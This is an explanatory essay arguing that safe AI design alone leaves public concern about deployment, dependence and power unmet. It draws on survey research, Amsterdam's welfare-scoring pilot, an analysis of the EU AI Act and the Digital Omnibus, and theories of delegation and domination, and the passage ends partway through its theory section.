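# Public concern about AI: how systems are designed, how they are used, and who depends on them

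## The argument and the distinctions it rests on

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is what people outside the industry fear, distrust or object to in AI systems and in the organisations that use them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of such attitudes, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. Governments have responded with rules meant to make AI safe and "trustworthy", such as the European Union's AI Act. Critics of this approach argue that citizens worry less about how AI is built than about who uses it, how far society depends on it, and who can refuse it. If they are right, much of the worry could remain even if every model were safe.

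### A benefits office

Imagine a city office that pays income support. Until now officials have read each application, phoned the applicant if a document was missing, and decided. The office now buys an AI system to decide claims instead, and the system is a good one. It wrongly rejects fewer people than the officials did, its mistakes fall no more heavily on migrants or women than on anyone else, and outsiders cannot break into it. A woman whose claim it turns down might still object:

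- She cannot find a human being to speak to.
- She can appeal, but the appeal consists of running the same data through the same system.
- The officials who used to decide claims have left or lost the skill, so nobody in the office could work out her case by hand.
- One company supplies the system. The office could not drop it without months of unpaid claims, and the company knows this when the contract comes up for renewal.
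- Nobody asked her, or anyone else who lives on benefits, whether the office should adopt it.

Three terms help to sort these complaints. *Design* means the choices developers make about data, training, testing, accuracy, robustness, built-in safeguards and features before anyone uses a system. *Deployment* is the decision to use a system for a given purpose, on given people, under given rules. *Model safety* means that the model does not cause harm through error, misbehaviour or easy misuse. The system in the example is assumed to be safe in this sense.

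*Dependence* is the state in which a person, institution or country can no longer easily do without a system or its supplier. *Overreliance* is trusting a system's output more than its quality warrants. The two often occur together, and *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 1,725 risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, puts misplaced trust and "emotional or material dependence" under one heading. But better design can reduce overreliance while increasing dependence. An official who signs off a wrong decision without opening the file is overrelying on the system, and a more accurate system makes that habit less harmful. Dependence may well grow as the system improves, because the office has less reason to keep staff who could manage without it.

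A *power imbalance* is a relation in which one side decides how to use AI and the other side bears the result without a say. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes this with a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who called possible damage a risk if it may follow from one's own decision and a danger if it comes from outside. A sixteenth-century sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic took the risk of capture by pirates, while a slave forced aboard the same ship was in danger of it. Similarly, the benefits office takes a risk when it deploys the system, and the claimant faces a danger. Luhmann thought trust applied only to risks, so on this view it makes little sense to ask the claimant to trust the system, because she had no decision to make.

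Design and deployment are hard to separate in practice. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own categories of before and after deployment, since developers now release, monitor, retrain and update models in continuous cycles. As a rough test, a complaint is about design if the supplier could fix the problem by shipping a better product while the office changed nothing. The missing appeal is a mixed case because the office has to put a person in charge of appeals, but that person needs a system that records why it rejected the claim. The other four complaints are for the office, or the politicians above it, to answer.

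### The argument in four steps

1. Most public concern about AI is about use, dependence and control.
2. Safety rules act mainly on design.
3. Safe design does not remove the causes of concern about use, dependence and control.
4. So safety rules alone will leave much public concern unmet.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the claim that most public concern is about use and control. If only a third of it were, safety rules that didn't address that third would still leave a good deal of concern unmet. The claim about "most" matters for the more ambitious complaint that regulators have their priorities backwards. Evidence that people put accuracy first would refute that complaint but not the conclusion.

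**What people are concerned about.** The argument gains support if people who rank their worries or state them freely put the loss of human judgement or the inability to refuse ahead of errors and security. The opposite order would count against it. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025), a survey of 3,513 UK residents, found that the most common concerns across eight uses of AI were overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement, mistakes, and a lack of transparency in decisions. This result is split because mistakes are a matter of design, while overreliance looks like a matter of use, though some people may have ticked it because they expect the technology to be wrong. Open conversation can bring out the same themes. In *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), several of the 60 Budapest students interviewed thought dystopian stories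 raised real questions about control, dependence and autonomy.

Experts' lists of AI risks are no guide to public opinion. Slattery and colleagues found that existing frameworks place 62% of risks after deployment and only 13% before it. These figures also record when a harm occurs, and a flaw that developers built in during training usually does its harm later, once someone uses the system. The panel of 272 experts behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) doesn't represent the public either. One anonymous member expected harm to come less from malfunction than from "unsafe usage by people who don't understand their limitations". That is one expert's view, and the remedy it suggests, better-informed users, would not help a claimant who never touches the system.

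**What safety rules act on.** Whether safety rules act mainly on design can be settled by reading the legal texts to see which duties fall on the builder, which fall on the user, and which of them an affected person can invoke. The AI Act places duties on both builders and users, so the answer is a matter of degree. Paaßen and colleagues argue that frameworks for trustworthy AI amount to checklists of system requirements. Yet they describe those checklists as covering how people use systems as well as how they design and train them, and the EU guidelines they cite include human oversight and accountability. If those entries have legal force, the claim that safety rules act mainly on design is harder to defend.

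Safe design does not remove every reason to distrust an AI system. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses a certified scoring system to predict customers' future illnesses and set premiums accordingly. A customer may reasonably distrust the system because the insurer profits from overestimating risk (even if it never does so), because the customer cannot see how the scoring works, or because a machine should not make such a decision at all. Design could partly address the second reason, but certification would not remove the other two. The example shows that such distrust can be justified, but finding out how many people feel it requires empirical research.

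Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, came close to testing the benefits-office case. In three studies, they asked 3,249 people in the US and UK about AI programs that handled welfare claims faster than officials but, in most versions, wrongly rejected more people. The UK study had 1,462 participants, about half of them claimants of Universal Credit, a benefit for low-income households. These participants marked their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). When the AI was exactly as fast and as accurate as the officials, the average answer was 45.4, a slight preference for humans, though individual answers varied enormously.

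Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to accept AI, by an average of 5.7 points across all the versions. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. This matters for the power imbalance because the people likely to decide on such a system, or to speak up for claimants, are mostly not claimants.

Another result from the same study is awkward for the argument. The researchers told some participants, chosen at random, that a claimant could appeal to a public servant. Participants believed this, but their preferences did not change by a statistically significant amount. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's plain-language summary of the research, describes the result a little more favorably, as a slight gain in trust that left the basic assessment unchanged. People may discount a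 right of appeal they have only read about on a screen, or the lack of one may not be what bothers them.

A real example is Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored benefits applications so that investigators could look harder at the suspicious ones. It did not decide claims. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) says the city took nearly every precaution experts recommend, including bias tests, outside consultants and a model whose workings people could inspect. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients and advocates, still wanted the project stopped. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate", given that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city ran its first tests of the model two months later. City councillors learned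 of the live pilot in the month it began, and one of them, Elisabeth IJmker, complained that the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

So far this case fits the argument ideally, because people objected to the use of the system before there were any test results. But the Participation Council also feared discrimination, and one member, Anke van der Vliet, called that "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition. The pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, showed that the fear was justified. The model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. The alderman in charge ended the project in November 2023 and gave the bias as the reason. We can't tell from this whether recipients would have kept objecting to a model that worked. Paul de Koning, who managed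 the pilot, thinks the council as a whole would never have backed it.

If worry about use and control fell after a government regulated only the design of AI, that would refute the conclusion that regulating design alone leaves public concern unmet. If worry held steady while systems became measurably safer, that would support it. Surveys instead record people's predictions of how they would feel. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 72% said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of procedures for appealing decisions. The first question did not separate laws about design from laws about use. The second result is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Dong and colleagues, in which actually mentioning appeal made little difference, so such predictions should be treated with care.

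### Worry, distrust and the wish for a rule

Survey findings about AI often combine worry, distrust and support for rules, although these can occur separately. Worry is expecting or fearing harm. Distrust of an institution is doubt that it will act competently or in one's interest. Wanting a rule is a political preference. The claimant may dread the system's decision but think the office is decent. Her neighbour, who will never claim benefits, may distrust the office without being worried. A third person may be neither worried nor distrustful and still want an inspector, just as most people want restaurants to be inspected.

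Researchers make similar distinctions. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) stress in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that what people think about AI differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In their review of surveys, mostly American and British, the public supports regulation of AI but has low to middling trust in technology companies, and often little more in the governments that would regulate it. A single score for "attitude to AI" would hide that combination. Biały and colleagues separate perception, attitude, opinion, acceptance and trust, and complain that authors use the words interchangeably. In the studies they reviewed, "trust" appears more than 100 times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about it.

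Question wording can also combine the three. Horton (2025), in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*, reports a poll of more than 2,000 UK adults for the innovation charity Nesta. In it, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, which measures institutional trust, and 41% believed AI "is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector". The second item combines a worry with support for a ban, so someone who thinks AI is dangerous but usable under strict rules has no good way to answer it.

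In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 59% were concerned about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare, but only 18% had heard of it before. Much of that concern must therefore be a reaction to the questionnaire's description. The reaction may be sensible, but it is different from a fear people already had. People can also worry about a technology they approve of. In the same survey, 91% thought facial recognition in policing was beneficial, and 39% were concerned about it.

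Demand for rules is the most consistent of the three but the least informative about what people want the rules to do. TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find* cites Ada Lovelace Institute polling in which 89% backed an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. Support for such a regulator doesn't show whether people want it to test models or inspect benefits offices. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports on a nine-country survey in which people wanted rules rather than bans, but 41% to 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral or undecided about AI's merits.

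Distrust is the hardest of the three to fit into the four-step argument. People direct it at the office or the company more than at the model, so better models would probably do little to reduce it. Paaßen and colleagues add that some distrust is justified and that citizens ought to keep it. If so, unmet concern is not always a failure of regulation, and a government that eliminated distrust without changing how its agencies use AI would make matters worse.

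### "Not enough" and "does not matter"

The argument concludes that safety is not enough. There is strong evidence that safety matters, though people sometimes hear the argument, and occasionally make it, as a claim that it does not. In the third study by Dong and colleagues, Americans chose between pairs of AI programs for handling welfare claims. Each 1% rise in wrongful rejections lowered the chance that people picked a program by about 1.1 percentage points, while each 1% cut in waiting time raised it by 0.2 points. In the UK study, higher error rates were also associated with a greater loss of trust in the government that would use the system, and this link was clearly stronger than the one between trust and speed.

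The two claims lead to different predictions. If safety did not matter, people would not care about error rates, but they plainly do. If safety is not enough, some reluctance should remain when error rates are equal, and the UK study found a small amount. The remedies also depend on each other. An appeals desk can correct a few wrongful rejections a week, but a system that wrongly rejected one claimant in three would overwhelm it.

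## What the EU AI Act asks of those who build AI and those who use it

According to step 2 of the argument, safety rules act mainly on design. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is detailed enough to test this. Article 1 lists four aims: a working internal market, support for innovation, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU uses "trustworthy" to mean lawful, ethical and robust.

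The Act takes its method from European product-safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that a product, such as a lift, meets certain requirements before they sell it. Because AI can also be used to make decisions about people, such as rejecting a benefit claim, lawmakers added rules for organisations that use AI and some rights for the people affected. The *provider* is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system under their own authority. The benefits office is therefore a deployer, while the claimant is neither a provider nor a deployer. Many of the duties do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them.

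### Sorting systems by purpose

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices at the highest level, such as social scoring. *High-risk* systems are legal only if they meet mandatory requirements. For limited-risk systems, such as ordinary chatbots, the main requirement is to disclose that AI is involved. The remaining systems are subject to almost no requirements. Separate rules cover *general-purpose models*, such as large language models, which can serve many uses.

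Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* summarises the annex's areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, justice and border management. The annex lists particular purposes within each area, and one entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The benefits office's system is therefore high-risk however accurate it is. Using the same language model to draft the office's newsletter would not be high-risk.

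The Act is not only about design, so the simplest version of step 2 is wrong. Article 7 also shows this. Before adding new uses to Annex III, the Commission, the EU's executive, must consider factors including whether people can realistically opt out of the outcome and how much more power the deployer has than they do. Lawmakers were clearly worried about power and people's ability to refuse when they decided which systems need strict rules, though that doesn't mean the rules themselves address those worries.

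Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. A program that only sorts scanned payslips into folders would probably qualify for this exemption, since it performs a narrow procedural task. A system that profiles people never qualifies, and Amsterdam's Smart Check, which scored individual applicants, would almost certainly count as profiling.

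The provider makes this judgement itself, and neither the office nor the claimant has any part in it. Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, find this reliance on companies' self-assessment worrying. As a check, the provider must document its reasoning before selling the system, give that documentation to the authorities on request, and enter the system in a public EU database. The Digital Omnibus kept the database entry but shortened the form.

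### What providers must do

Articles 8 to 17 contain the main duties of a provider of a high-risk system:

- Article 8: meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, given the system's purpose and the state of the art.
- Article 9: identify, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life.
- Article 10: use training and test data that are relevant and representative, and check them for bias.
- Article 11: write technical documentation before selling the system.
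- Article 12: make the system record events automatically.
- Article 13: give deployers instructions that explain its accuracy, limits and known risks.
- Article 14: build it so that people can oversee, override and stop it.
- Article 15: make it appropriately accurate, robust and secure against attack.
- Article 16: complete the official assessment, attach the CE mark, register the system and correct faults.
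- Article 17: run a quality management system with written procedures for design and testing.

This list supports step 2 well. Only Articles 13 and 14 deal much with what deployers do, and even those set out what the provider must build or write down. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, lists bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by outsiders and a lack of transparency among the risks that these requirements address. The Regulation's list is not exhaustive, but every risk it names is a property of the system.

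Article 9 requires providers to manage only the risks they can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If the benefits office dismisses its caseworkers a year after buying the system, the resulting dependence is a risk to claimants, but the provider doesn't have to manage it. Article 9 comes closer than any other provision to stating step 2 explicitly.

The Act gives more attention to overreliance. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to stay aware of their own tendency to trust its output too much. This bears on the most common concern in the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, overreliance on technology at the expense of professional judgement. The article addresses officials who approve a system's output without checking it, but it does much less about the judgement officials lose when they no longer decide cases themselves.

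### Standards and who checks

The Act leaves details such as what counts as "appropriately" accurate to technical standards, as product-safety law usually does. The Commission asks two private bodies, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Under Article 40, authorities presume that a provider who follows an officially published standard complies with the matching legal requirement. A provider can try to prove compliance another way, but following a standard is cheaper and safer.

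Among the uses listed in Annex III, the EU AI Act currently provides for conformity assessment by outside bodies only for biometric systems. A company that sells a benefits system, for example, checks its own product and declares that it complies, though national authorities can intervene later.

The standards are also late. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the Commission requested them in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, while the others were still in development.

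Standards work best for things that engineers can measure. A committee can define a test for error rates and specify what a log file must contain. It has no comparable way to settle whether a city should automate benefit decisions at all, and few people would want it to. The more the Act relies on standards, the more its practical requirements will concern how systems are designed rather than how they are used. The committees' membership also matters, and Lima and colleagues doubt that civil society will have an adequate voice on them.

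### What deployers may not do, and what they must do

Article 5 bans some uses of AI. Employers may not use it to read employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and police may not use live facial recognition in public spaces, except in defined cases. Better accuracy would not make either practice legal. In the preamble, lawmakers justify the ban on reading emotions partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. That ban governs what some people may do to others with AI, so it is hard to see the Act as a design code.

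The newest bans cover both the design and the use of AI that creates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by selling a system made for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to create such material, so a magazine that retouches landscapes with a badly protected image generator is not in breach.

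Article 4 requires providers and deployers to support AI literacy among their staff. Until July 2026, they had to ensure a sufficient level of it. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures" and explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

Article 26 sets out most of the duties of deployers of high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a risk. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before starting to use such a system. Deployers must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

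Article 27 adds a *fundamental rights impact assessment*, which public bodies and private companies providing public services must complete before first use. The requirement also covers companies that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, which would include the insurer imagined by Paaßen and colleagues. The assessment describes who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system and how the organisation will handle complaints. The deployer then notifies an authority of the result, but a bad result does not automatically stop the project.

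Article 50 requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, providers of AI image, audio and text generators to mark the output in machine-readable form, and deployers to label deepfakes. Article 85 lets anyone complain to an authority about a suspected infringement. Article 86 gives a person who has faced a significant adverse decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

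Suppose that the benefits office complies with all of this. The claimant will know that an AI system was involved, and she can demand an explanation. That is real progress on her position in the original example, but it takes her only part of the way:

- The office needs a competent human overseer, but that person does not have to speak to her.
- The office has to describe its complaints procedure, and a procedure that feeds the same data into the same system might well pass. She can complain to an authority, but only about a breach of the Act, and a wrong decision by a compliant system is not necessarily a breach. (Data-protection law gives a limited right to human intervention.)
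- The overseers must understand the system. Nobody in the office has to be able to decide a claim without it.
- Nothing in the Act limits what the supplier can charge when the contract comes up for renewal, or helps the office to move to another one.
- The office must name the groups that the system affects, but it can do so without asking them. The explanatory paragraphs suggest involving their representatives, and Article 27 leaves this out.

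The third and fourth items also matter for safety because of the duty to suspend a risky system. An office with no caseworkers and no second supplier could comply only by leaving claims unpaid, so it has a strong motive to decide that the risk isn't serious. The duty works best for organisations that could manage without the system, but the Act does nothing to preserve that ability.

### General-purpose models and the Commission's powers

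Articles 51 to 56 address the companies that make the underlying models. Providers must document their models, give technical information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the duties are lighter for some open-source models. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, including by simulated attack, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

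The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the number of business and private users is among the criteria. A model could therefore face the stricter rules because half of Europe's companies rely on it. But those rules require tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security, and a provider could meet them all while its customers found it harder each year to leave. As with Article 7, the lawmakers used a fact about society to select the models but prescribed mostly technical remedies.

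No official technical standard for these models exists, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary Code of Practice from 2025. Following the Code gives a company a practical way to show compliance, but not the legal presumption of compliance that comes with a standard.

Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, see this arrangement as part of a pattern in which European regulators treat social conflicts as technical problems and let large technology companies help write and carry out the rules for their own products. They compared the Act, the Code and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, and argue that this pattern deepens Europe's reliance on those companies. The articles on general-purpose models largely support the first point,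 but Article 5 fits it badly, because a ban on emotion recognition at work is not a technical solution. Comparing three documents can show how officials think about AI, but it can't establish that the rules have made Europe more dependent.

The Commission does at least have considerable powers over the companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict or recall it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, sole responsibility for many systems that providers build on their own models, and for AI within very large online platforms and search engines. The European Parliament and Council allow the Office's staff to enter business premises, copy records and question employees.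 If a company continues to disobey, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

These powers do not cover most deployers. If a model company sold the benefits system directly to the city, the AI Office would supervise the company, while a national authority would supervise the city. The powers also become harder to use as more people depend on a model. If hundreds of public offices use a model to pay benefits, recalling it would hurt the people the recall is supposed to protect.

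### Where the duties fall

This table sorts the duties by what they mainly affect. "Dependence" includes anything that would help a person or organisation manage without a system or its supplier, or that responds to widespread reliance. "Power" includes anything that restrains the stronger side on behalf of those affected, or that those affected can use themselves.

| Provision | Design | Use | Dependence | Power |
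|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literacy (4) | – | Training and support for staff | – | – |
| Banned practices (5) | Safeguards against sexual images | Bans on certain purposes and settings | – | Protection of workers, pupils and others from certain uses |
| Provider duties (8–13, 15–17) | Data, testing, records, accuracy, security | Instructions for deployers | Possible back-up plans for technical failure | – |
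| Human oversight (14) | Means to override and stop the system | Help against overreliance | – | – |
| Deployer duties (26) | – | Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension | – | Notice to workers and people subject to decisions |
| Rights assessment (27) | – | Assessment before first use | – | Description of affected groups and complaints procedure |
| Disclosure (50) | Marks on synthetic content | Labels on deepfakes | – | Knowledge that AI is involved |
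| General-purpose models (51–56) | Tests, documentation, security | Information for companies that build on the model | Number of users can trigger stricter duties | – |
| Complaint (85) | – | – | – | Complaint about a breach of the Act |
| Explanation (86) | – | – | – | Explanation of a significant decision |

The Act's rules on design are the most detailed, but the use column has more entries, so "mainly on design" fairly describes where the Act goes into detail but not its scope. Counting entries is a crude method, though, because one ban can matter more to an employee than ten duties to write documentation.

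The dependence column is nearly empty. Article 15 mentions back-up plans, but only as one technical way to keep a system running, and the number of users matters only for deciding which models get stricter rules. Neither entry would help the benefits office drop its supplier or keep staff who can work without the system.

The power column is fuller but consists largely of information. People learn that a system exists, how it contributed to a decision and where to complain. This information can help a claimant argue her case under other laws. Equality bodies and similar authorities can also obtain documents about a system through the national regulator, which gives her a potential ally with more expertise. Only Article 5 takes decisions away from the stronger side altogether, because lawmakers have banned certain uses for everyone. The Act gives people no right to refuse a lawful use for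 themselves and no vote on whether to adopt it.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it was never meant to do everything. In its impact assessment, the European Commission presented the AI rules as one of three complementary initiatives, alongside new liability rules and revised product-safety laws. The reply is reasonable, because other laws may cover what the AI Act leaves out.

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European specialists in mid-2024, mainly from universities, think tanks and EU institutions. In the first round, 55% of the 22 respondents were especially concerned about concentration of power as a risk to democratic societies, 46% about disinformation and 41% about algorithmic discrimination. The panel considered more citizen participation in AI governance desirable but unlikely. Only two of the first-round respondents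 came from industry, so a panel with more company representatives might have ranked the risks differently.

### How the Commission consulted citizens

Citizens could comment before the Commission drafted the law. It ran an online survey about its plans from 19 February to 14 June 2020. The survey covered the development and uptake of AI, options for regulation, and safety and liability, according to the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) page. Lima and colleagues report that 406 citizens responded, about 34% of all respondents. The others included companies, public bodies, researchers and campaign groups.

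*Commission*, Wahl's summary for the European criminal-law journal *eucrim*, reports that 90% of participants feared that AI could breach fundamental rights. Overall, 42.5% wanted to limit compulsory rules to high-risk applications, while 30.6% were sceptical of such a limit. The limit, which the Act adopted, had the support of 55% of business respondents and 39% of citizens.

This is weaker evidence about public concern than it may seem. The 39% are the citizens who supported the limit, and the other 61% include people with no opinion or a different answer as well as opponents. The question was also about which systems should carry duties, so a citizen who wanted accuracy tests for every chatbot would have given the same answer as one who wanted a right to refuse. The result does suggest that many citizens wanted broader rules than they got. In a later study of 1,421 people, Lima and colleagues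 found that participants wanted regulation for all 48 systems they were shown.

The respondents had also chosen to take part, and some had help. The digital-rights network EDRi (2020) published a guide to answering the questions, which recommended the lowest score for promoting AI in business and the public sector, arguing that the value of AI depends on how people develop and deploy it. The guide also urged the Commission to include "democratic oversight of AI in the public sector" and consultation with affected communities. These demands are almost exactly what the power column lacks, but they come from an organised group, and the totals don't show how many citizens agreed.

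The survey's wording made such answers harder to give. Lima and colleagues complain that it presented the risk-based approach as the only option, with questions such as whether respondents agreed with the Commission's way of identifying high-risk applications. People could object to the proposed categories, but the survey had no option for a different kind of law. When the Commission asked for comments on a more concrete plan between July and September 2020, only seven citizens replied, about 5% of all respondents.

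Organisations were similarly divided. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the 2020 consultation from businesses, campaign groups, research institutes and other organisations in the EU. All types of organisation expressed concerns and supported some regulation. Businesses were less concerned than the others and preferred laxer rules, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

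### What the Digital Omnibus changed, and what applies in December 2026

The European Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, COM(2025) 836. Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, on 29 June. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk rules were due to start.

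The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, stresses that the law's main provisions and risk-based approach remain. This is accurate about the law's structure. The largest change is to the dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists along with the start of enforcement.

| Rules | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
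| Original eight bans (5) | In application since February 2025 |
| Bans on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material (5) | In application since 2 December 2026 |
| AI literacy (4) | In application since February 2025, weaker since July 2026 |
| General-purpose models (51–56) | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Disclosure (50) | In application since August 2026; older generators had until 2 December to start marking their output |
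| Complaint and explanation (85, 86) | Formally in application since August 2026 |
| Classification, provider and deployer duties, rights assessment (6–27) | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |

The last row contains most of what this section put in the design column and much of what it put in the use column. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to missing standards and guidance and to the slow creation of national authorities. The lack of standards is a good reason to postpone the accuracy requirement, but a poor reason to postpone telling workers that their employer uses a high-risk system, which requires no technical standard. Both duties are in the same chapter of the Act, and the lawmakers postponed its first three sections together.

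Some critics think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they delay the requirements but leave them in place. If Raposo is right about the burden, adding duties on dependence and power would make it worse. A lawmaker could accept both that the Act requires too much of providers and that it gives claimants too little.

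The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, but that right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that classifies them as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A benefits office that receives a request today could make a decent case, on the wording alone, that it does not yet have such a system under the Act.

A further exemption covers high-risk systems that were on the market before their rules start to apply. Their providers and deployers don't have to follow those rules until someone significantly changes the system's design. The exemption includes later copies of the same model, even if they have new users and affect new people. An employer could therefore buy a recruitment program in 2029 that first went on sale in 2026 and use it on applicants without taking on the high-risk duties. Systems meant for public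 authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030, so the claimant may have to wait until then for the Act's full protection, and the job applicant could wait longer.

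## Theory: why a safe system can still leave people without control

The AI Act does little about dependence, and it addresses imbalances of power mostly through information. These limits matter because, according to step 3 of the argument, even a safe system can leave the causes of concern about use, dependence and control in place. Political scientists, philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers have each given reasons to think so. Their theories can show how a safe system might leave people without control, but not how many people would mind.

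### Delegation that is hard to reverse

Political scientists often analyse delegation with principal-agent theory. A *principal* hands a task to an *agent*, who knows more about the work and may want something different. A homeowner who hires a builder can't watch every pipe go in, and so needs some way to inspect the work, demand repairs and, if it comes to that, hire someone else. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, apply the theory to governments that delegate tasks to AI, and name three points at which control can slip away:

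- *Assessability* is whether those who hand over the task can understand and check the system's decisions. A manager can ask a caseworker why she rejected a claim. With an opaque system, the manager may have only the results to go on.
- *Dependency* is their word for dependence on the government's side: can it take the task back? Once the caseworkers have gone and the office has reorganised itself around the system, reversal becomes slow and expensive.
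- *Contestability* is whether a person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it changed. A human reviewer on paper may not be enough, because reviewers tend to defer to the machine or lack the time to look properly.

Wuttke and colleagues expect good results to cause these problems, a pattern they call "failure by success". In the benefits office, for example, the system might clear the backlog in its first year, so the manager doesn't replace two caseworkers who retire. In the third year, the office gives it the complicated claims as well. In the sixth, the supplier doubles its price or the council wants different rules, and nobody is left who could run the service while the office looks for an alternative. Each of the manager's decisions was sensible at the time, and the system never malfunctioned. An office with a bad system would have kept its caseworkers, so safe design may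 increase dependence.

The theory is weakest in its account of the agent. In the classic version, agents are self-interested, which is why principals have to watch them. Wuttke and colleagues accept that AI has no interests of its own, and replace self-interest with biased data, faulty specifications and badly chosen goals. But a safe system is supposed to be largely free of these design faults. That leaves a supplier with its own interests and an office that has given up the means to do without that supplier. A city that contracts out its refuse collection and sells its lorries is in much the same position. So the theory may describe an old problem with outsourcing more than a new one with AI. Even then, the claim that safe design solves the problem fails, because better lorries wouldn't make the city less dependent on its contractor.

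The prediction about public opinion is also less certain than the mechanism. Wuttke and colleagues say that direct evidence of how people react to widespread government AI is still limited. In their own experiment, reading about any of the three problems reduced people's sense of control, but the descriptions were hypothetical. The slide is not inevitable either, because an office could keep a few caseworkers practiced at the work, at a cost.

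Wuttke and colleagues' account has another gap, which matters more for the claimant. It treats the public as the ultimate principal, for whom governments and their systems act. But most of the public never claims income support, and a majority could be happy with what the office does. The office could also regain full control of its system, with expert staff and a cheap way out of the contract, and still treat her however it liked. Explaining what is wrong with that requires a theory about her relation to the office.

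### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed such a theory from a republican tradition that runs from Rome through the Italian city-states to the American colonists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), Pettit describes freedom as living without a master. The colonists may have owed London only a penny in tax, but a parliament that could take the penny could also take everything else, and even under a kindly government they would have had no means of stopping it.

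*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) sets out Pettit's conditions for *domination*. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices the other is in a position to make. Someone can interfere without dominating, for example by locking the drinks cupboard at an alcoholic's request. Understanding freedom as the absence of domination differs from the more familiar view, which Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty, that people are free as long as nobody obstructs them.

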